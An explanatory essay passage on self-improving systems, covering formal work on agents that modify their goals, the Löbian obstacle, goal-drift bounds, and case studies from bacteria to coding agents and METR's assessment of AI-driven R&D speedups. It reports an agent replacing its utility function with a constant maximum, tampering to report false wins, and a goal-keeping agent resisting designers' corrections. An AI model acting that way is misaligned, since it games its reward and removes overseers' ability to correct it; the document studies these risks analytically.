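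In their model, an agent makes two choices at every step. It chooses an action in the world, and it chooses the policy or utility function that it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future event with the utility function it will have at that time.
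- An **ignorant** agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy would go on choosing its actions whatever it did to itself.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that its modified self will choose its later actions.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops trying. It also gives each step 10% less weight than the one before, so a constant reward of 1 adds up to 10.

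| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For the hedonistic agent, always switching to the constant utility function is an optimal policy. The ignorant agent has no reason to modify itself and no reason to avoid it, so it may do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions in the situations it reaches.

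Everitt and colleagues measure all three agents by their original utility function. The hedonistic agent can do arbitrarily badly by that standard while its own score is perfect.

The result for the realistic agent does not rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, because this changes the information the agent receives and not its utility function. The result also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. The most important limit for the study of self-improvement is that the agent starts with an optimal policy, so it cannot get better at choosing actions. A system that can still improve might misjudge a modification and lose its goal by accident.

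### Trusting a successor

To keep its goal as it changes, a system also needs a way to tell whether a new version will serve that goal. This is difficult because the new version should be more capable. If a chess engine could predict every move of its successor, it could play those moves itself, and the successor would be no stronger. The old engine therefore has to evaluate the new one on general grounds, without checking each move in advance.

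The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection in *New report* (2015). Many standard models of agents do not allow for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, calls such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. One example is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and so are its successors.

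Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component suggests other actions, each with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks each proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

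All the proofs use a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference. Someone who believes that everything T proves is true can conclude that the agent never does worse than its default. The trouble begins when the agent considers building a successor of the same design:

1. The agent reads the successor's program and proves in T that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof in T that this is safe.
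2. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that those actions will actually be safe.
3. It therefore needs the principle "if T proves a statement, the statement is true".
4. T cannot supply this principle in general unless T is inconsistent, in which case its proofs are worthless.

This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013. The fourth step follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take any statement S, even "0 = 1", and construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S". (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.)

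- Suppose T proves L. T can also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together these give a proof of S.
- T is strong enough to reproduce that reasoning, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
- Now add the principle "if T proves S, then S". T then proves "if T proves L, then S", which is L itself.
- T has now proved L, so by the first step it also proves S.

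A theory that includes the principle for every statement therefore proves every statement, including "0 = 1". Without the principle, the agent cannot use this argument to prove a successor safe and approve it, even if the successor is safe and reasons exactly as the agent does.

### Too much trust

Assuming that the successor's proofs are correct also leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is for a button to be pressed eventually. It considers waiting and reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that waiting is fine. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

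An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the procrastination paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that its later self will be right, so it presses the button now. A good solution has to let the agent approve safe successors without letting it put things off forever.

One partial solution uses a stack of theories. T₀ is ordinary set theory, and each theory above it adds the principle that whatever the theory below proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. But each successor has a weaker theory than the one before, and after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can approve no more successors.

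Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories without this countdown. In each theory, one can show that the next theory's proofs are correct, but only for statements that a checkable condition holds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no finite wait could prove it false. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put the goal of collecting discounted reward into this form, so an agent with that goal could justify any number of rewrites.

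The Löbian obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it cannot prove that a successor using them will reach only true conclusions. It also cannot rule out that, if it continues unchanged, a contradiction in the axioms will let it prove that some action is good, and that this action will happen to be the best one available. It therefore cannot prove that the rewrite would do better.

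### Trust without proofs

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch a proof that some agents have no reason to modify themselves. These agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

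Their simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If reward depends only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks, a policy that includes self-modification can do no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and never has to trust a later self.

A more useful result covers an agent that makes each decision separately and does not know in advance what it will decide later. This agent also has no reason to modify itself, but only under strong assumptions, one of which is that its decisions do not conflict. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely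 to be red, it will choose red, although choosing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

The theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Their results therefore show that probabilistic agents can trust themselves in principle, but not yet how an agent with limited computing power could do so. Probabilities do not remove the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that it reappears in almost the same form in a system that Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

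Systems that accept changes based on experiments, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, do not need a proof that their successors are reliable, but experiments can miss rare failures. If a new version abandons the goal in one of every thousand situations, a hundred randomly chosen tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

### Making each change smaller than the last

If a system cannot be sure of keeping its goals exactly, it might still limit how far they drift. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. Let Gₜ be its goals after t periods and d(G, G′) the distance between two sets of goals. The metagoal is to ensure that

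d(Gₜ₊₁, Gₜ) < c · d(Gₜ, Gₜ₋₁), for some fixed c below 1

Each change must then be smaller than the last by at least the factor c. Take a robot that cares only about chess but can shift some of its concern to checkers, and measure distance by the weight it moves. If the first change is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the total drift is less than

0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2

Chess therefore always keeps a weight of at least 0.8. If each change lowered its weight by 0.1, the weight would reach zero after ten changes. On a scale with no end points, equal changes in the same direction would add up without limit.

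It is not enough for the changes to get smaller. Changes of 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper bound. They don't meet Goertzel's condition because the ratio of each change to the previous one approaches 1.

The condition limits later changes only in proportion to the first one. If the first change moves a goal by 5 units, the bound is 10. The distance a goal moves also may not predict how much behaviour changes. Suppose a robot always plays the game it values more. If it gives chess a weight of 0.6, a shift of 0.2 towards checkers will make it switch entirely to checkers, but if it starts at 1, it will keep playing chess after the same shift.

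Goertzel lists several other ways the proposal could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, rare events might change its goals drastically, or later self-modifications might weaken the metagoal. He also considers systems that can change the metagoal and the measure of distance, and requires those changes to shrink too.

Random disturbances can also keep the changes from shrinking to zero. If each change is half the size of the last plus a disturbance of 0.01, the changes settle at 0.02. Goertzel expects small, continuing changes like these and argues that the metagoal would stop the goals from drifting far. But the sum above no longer guarantees this, because a thousand changes of 0.02 in the same direction add up to 20.

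To support his view, Goertzel argues that the system as a whole would settle into a single stable pattern, whatever state it started in. If this were literally true, a robot that began by loving chess and one that began by loving checkers would end up with the same goals. Those goals would be stable, but at least one robot would have lost its original ones. The bound of 0.2 does not depend on this claim, because it requires only a suitable measure of distance and a system that meets the condition every time.

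### When a system should change its goals

Keeping a goal is desirable only if the goal was right to begin with. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers specify a utility function incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also stop learning what people want. If its utility function changes as it learns, it has a reason to prevent future changes because it judges them by its present function. One way around this is to make "what people want" the fixed goal and treat the agent's current idea of it as a belief, so that new evidence changes the belief but not the goal.

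People may let their values change for a similar reason. Bostrom suggests that we often accept such changes because we do not know precisely what our final goals are. Someone who gives up a career in law to teach may have discovered what they wanted all along. They have improved when judged by the goal of a satisfying life, even though they are now worse at winning cases.

This explanation does not cover every change of values. A person who cared only about money may come to care about strangers, even though none of their earlier goals favoured the change. Many people would call this an improvement, but they would be judging it by their own values or by a moral standard, not by the person's original goal.

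Goertzel thinks advanced AI systems, like people, will preserve themselves while growing into forms their earlier versions could not have understood. He doubts that fixed rules would hold such systems, since they could find ways around the rules or persuade others to change them. Instead of stable goals, he proposes "moderated goal evolution", in which the metagoal keeps the pace of change near a chosen target. If the robot could move at most 0.05 of its weight from chess to checkers each year, it could still change completely in 20 years, but its owners would have time to notice and object. Goertzel also suggests combining the two approaches, so that goals evolve when conditions allow and stay fixed when there is too much uncertainty.

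If a system's goals keep changing, measuring its improvement each year by the goal it had at the start of that year can show progress every year even when there is none overall. Suppose a program aims to win at chess in the first year and at checkers in the second. In the first year its win rate rises from 40% to 60% at chess and falls from 60% to 40% at checkers. In the second year both changes reverse. The program has gained 20 percentage points each year on the goal it had at the time, but both win rates are back where they started. Omohundro describes the same problem for an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps travelling in circles. To detect the problem, an observer also has to score the program on a goal that stays the same for both years.

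## Which real systems meet the definition

Whether a real system is self-improving, and to what extent, depends on what the system is, what its goal is, whether it passes the restart test, whether it caused the gain, and whether it also gets better at improving. The answers differ among living things, organisations and AI systems, and sometimes there are two answers for the same system.

### A bacterium and an immune system

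The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off again in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so it travels further toward food than away from it. If a current carries it away from the food, it works its way back, so it has a goal.

The cell also adjusts itself. Chemical marks on its receptors change with the surrounding concentration, so the cell can detect small changes in both weak and strong solutions. But the marks reflect only where the cell has just been. If someone puts it back at its starting point, the marks return to their old level within minutes. The second climb then takes about as long as the first, so the bacterium is a fixed process.

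The immune system fits the definition better. After an infection, white blood cells called B cells multiply if their antibodies bind to the microbe. As they divide, the genes for those antibodies mutate at a rate of about one letter in a thousand per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. Most changes do not help. The cells then compete for fragments of the microbe and for signals from other cells, and the ones that bind most tightly tend to survive and divide again. Over several weeks this process, called affinity maturation, commonly makes the antibodies bind ten to a hundred times more tightly.

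A second infection by the same microbe is a natural restart test. Antibody levels usually take a week or more to peak after the first infection but three to five days after the second, when they typically reach a hundred to a thousand times the earlier level.

The immune system causes this gain even when a doctor starts the process with a vaccine, because the body itself produces the better antibodies. An injection of ready-made antibodies is like the technician setting the thermostat's lead. It protects the patient for a while but does not improve the patient's own immune response.

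Whether the immune system has improved overall depends on which infections go into the average. Michael Mina and colleagues reported in 2019 that measles wiped out 11% to 73% of the variety of antibodies in unvaccinated children. Those children became better at resisting measles but worse at resisting other diseases.

The immune system probably does not get much better at improving. Some memory B cells can go through affinity maturation again, but the method of mutation and selection stays the same. The gains also shrink, because tighter binding helps a B cell little once it can hold its target long enough to take it in.

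### Animals that learn

In experiments that Edward Thorndike published in 1898, a hungry cat had to work a simple mechanism to escape from a box. Thorndike then put it back in the same box, which is the restart test. One cat took 160 seconds to escape the first time and about 7 seconds after two dozen trials. The cat was the system, its goal was to get out, and its own attempts made it faster.

The cat's times do not show whether it also became a faster learner, because it faced the same box throughout. Harry Harlow tested this with monkeys in 1949. A monkey chose several times between two objects, one of which had food underneath. Harlow then replaced both objects with new ones and repeated this for more than 300 pairs.

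The first choice in each problem had to be a guess, so the second choice shows how much the monkey learned from a single trial. In the early problems, the second choice was only slightly better than chance. After about 250 problems, it was right about 97% of the time. The monkeys knew nothing about the new objects, so they must have carried over a better way of learning from earlier problems, which was to stay with an object that had food and otherwise switch.

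This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement. It soon reaches a ceiling because a monkey's accuracy on the second choice cannot exceed 100%.

### Evolution in a flask

Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* is an unusually direct restart test of evolution. In 1988 he started twelve populations from the same ancestor and gave them fresh sugar every day. Bacteria survive freezing, so his group can thaw the ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. After 50,000 generations, the descendants grew about 70% faster than the ancestor. Their growth rate rose quickly at first and has risen more slowly since, without levelling off.

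The system here is a line of descent, because no single bacterium improves. Lenski's group supplied the sugar but did not choose which bacteria survived, so the gain came from mutation and competition within the population. Six of the twelve populations even became slightly better at improving, as they evolved much higher mutation rates and their growth rates rose somewhat faster than those of the others.

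The first clause of the definition is the hardest for natural selection to meet. Biologists call an organism fit if it tends to leave many descendants, so natural selection "aims" at fitness only in the sense that whatever tends to spread does spread. This is close to calling any outcome a goal after the fact. Selection can also harm the population. Yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks sugar down outside the cell, where their neighbours can use it too. A mutant that doesn't make the enzyme can spread because it saves the resources needed to make it, but a population of only these mutants grows poorly on that sugar.

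In Lenski's flasks, an observer can avoid the problem by choosing growth on that sugar as the goal before the experiment begins. The populations could have failed to reach this goal, so it is not trivial. There is rarely such a fixed measure in the wild. If cheetahs and gazelles both become faster, cheetahs may catch no more gazelles than before. Lenski's populations meet the definition relative to a goal that people chose, but evolution in general has no agreed goal to measure it against.

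### A shipyard

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo ships of nearly identical design. The first took about eight months to build, and the average later fell to about six weeks. Because the task hardly changed from one ship to the next, the yards came close to passing a restart test.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson found that new equipment explained much of the rise in output per worker that earlier studies had attributed to experience. The government paid for most of this equipment. With cranes and buildings held constant, the yards still improved, but by less.

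Practice did not make the yards learn faster. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright had found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time a factory doubled the total number it had built. A factory that follows this pattern and needs 1,000 hours for its first aircraft needs 800 for the second, 640 for the fourth and 512 for the eighth. For each further 20% cut, the factory has to build twice as many aircraft as it did for the previous one.

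### A science

Science as a whole has no single goal, since scientists want different things, but some fields have fairly clear ones, such as working out the structures of proteins. Max Perutz started working on the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937 and published it in 1960. Given good crystals, a laboratory today can work out a comparable structure in days. The field has improved enormously by the restart test, and much of that improvement came from its own discoveries and instruments, together with computers from other fields.

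Yet further gains can become more expensive even as ability grows. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth from new ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that in the United States since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold. Growth is the product of the two, so it fell to 23/41 of its earlier rate, a little over half. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country would have had to double its researchers that often to keep growth constant.

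A field can get much better at solving old problems and still slow down because the remaining ones are harder, so these figures do not mean that researchers have become less able. In the restart test, today's scientists work on an old problem, while Bloom and colleagues measure how much work the next advance takes.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Thorstad cites an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, a figure Bloom and colleagues got by measuring growth in percentages. But a doubling in 2014 added roughly a million times as many transistors as one in the early 1970s, so research had become far more productive when measured by work per extra transistor. On the percentage scale, which matters more for economic growth, chip research fails Sunehag's criterion for recursive gain because each comparable improvement takes more work than the last.

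### A language model with fixed weights

A language model can improve during a conversation even though its weights never change. If a user shows it ten messages in an invented code and their meanings, it may be able to decode an eleventh. It will need the examples again in the next conversation, so it fails the restart test. Ren and colleagues exclude notes that an agent discards after a task for the same reason.

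If the text of the conversation counts as part of the system, the model and text together would meet the definition until the conversation ended. A store of notes that outlasts the conversation can preserve the improvement, as it did for some of the chess-playing agents that Singh and colleagues tested. The self-improving system is then the model together with its notes, while the model alone remains a fixed process.

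### A program that edits itself

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* goes further by changing the program around the model. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, powered by a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of its 80 rounds has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring.
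2. It studies the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. A smaller gain on the full set is to be expected when a search keeps the agents that happened to do well on a few tasks.

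Since the model was frozen, these gains came from better tools and working methods. For example, the agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Several attempts take more computation than one, so the gains might be smaller if every agent had the same computing budget for each task.

The improvements carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. The improvements also carried over to other tests, though less strongly. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, and the best agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5% on SWE-bench.

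To test whether the agents had also become better at making improvements, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at editing. In another version, the system kept only its latest working agent, so one bad edit made the next improvement harder. The archive avoids this by letting the search return to older agents. It also keeps weak agents that can have better descendants. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice got worse before it improved.

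The design assumes that an agent that does well on coding tests is also good at editing itself. This is plausible because editing itself is a coding task, but an agent can be good at one without being good at the other. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described by Ren and colleagues, instead evaluates an agent partly by how productive its descendants are.

### A program that edits its editor

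The assumption fails more obviously outside coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at changing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself, in one editable program. In the earlier system, people wrote the procedure for suggesting changes, and the agents could not alter it.

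Zhang and colleagues ran the new system on two tasks at once, five times for each method. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised making the robot walk forward, but the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible, which jumping does better than standing tall.

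| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The original agent scored zero on papers only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the correct format.

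The more important experiment applied the restart test to the meta agents, to see whether they had learned something general. Zhang and colleagues took the meta agents from the runs on papers and robots, kept them from changing further, and had them produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
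|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, the meta agents had built a record of which changes raised scores and a memory for their conclusions. In one note, a meta agent wrote that one version had judged papers too harshly and that a later version was more balanced but less accurate, and it proposed combining the two. Tracking results and using past conclusions in this way are useful for almost any task.

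The transferred meta agents' advantage may be mainly a head start. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. So the experiment shows that a program can become better at improving, but not that the process keeps speeding up. Zhang and colleagues agree that they have not established self-accelerating improvement, and note that people still set the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

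*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), also finds this in the wider field. Systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but existing studies do not show improvement that reliably accelerates.

### An AI company

An AI company such as Anthropic, including its staff, computers and models, can be a self-improving system in two ways, depending on its goal. If the goal is to solve tasks, each better model directly raises the company's ability. If the goal is to build better models, a steady series of them is only progress toward that goal, just as Flint's program gets closer to the square root of 2 at each step. In that case, the company's ability rises only if it can make the next advance faster with the same resources.

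The best evidence on which real systems meet the definition is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

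METR found that an index combining many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models.

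Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

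The company's resources also grew, which makes the growth clause harder to apply. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. According to Brinsa, one researcher at the company thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. The research group Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

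Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code of the same quality implies that researchers' output more than doubled, but others at METR disagree.

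People can work much faster without the company speeding up as much. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Suppose that AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and the other half consists of waiting for training runs. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it is only about 1.85 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this kind of limit because people cannot review code as quickly as AI writes it. Workers may also overstate the benefit. In a separate METR (2026) survey, users of AI tools reported that they worked a median of three times faster, but that the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times.

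One of Anthropic's internal tests closely resembles the restart test. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these figures do not mean that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times faster.

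Models have made less progress at deciding what to do. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. An AI judge rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So the company can be self-improving even if none of its models can improve on its own, and Anthropic says full recursive self-improvement has not happened yet.

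METR similarly judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

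A doubled pace does not show that improvements are multiplying, since Burtsev's R could still be below 1. It may not get easier to tell whether they are, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Verdicts

The table shows whether each system meets the definition for the goal listed. "Own doing" means that the system's activity caused at least a substantial part of the gain.

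| System | Goal | Passes the restart test | Own doing | Self-improving | Better at improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Reach food | No | No gain | No | No |
| Immune system | Resist a given microbe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Thorndike's cat | Escape from the box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Harlow's monkeys | Find the food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to a ceiling |
| Lenski's bacteria | Grow quickly (chosen by an observer) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that goal | Slightly, in some populations |
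| Liberty shipyards | Build ships quickly | Nearly a direct test; yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Protein crystallography | Work out structures | Yes, on old problems | Largely | Yes | Not measured |
| Language model with fixed weights | Do the user's task | No | No lasting gain | No | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Pass coding tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Hyperagents | Do well on the chosen tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not shown to accelerate |
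| Anthropic | Solve tasks | Yes, on fixed benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Probably, though its resources also grew |
| Anthropic | Build better models | No direct test; probably | Largely | Probably | Not shown |
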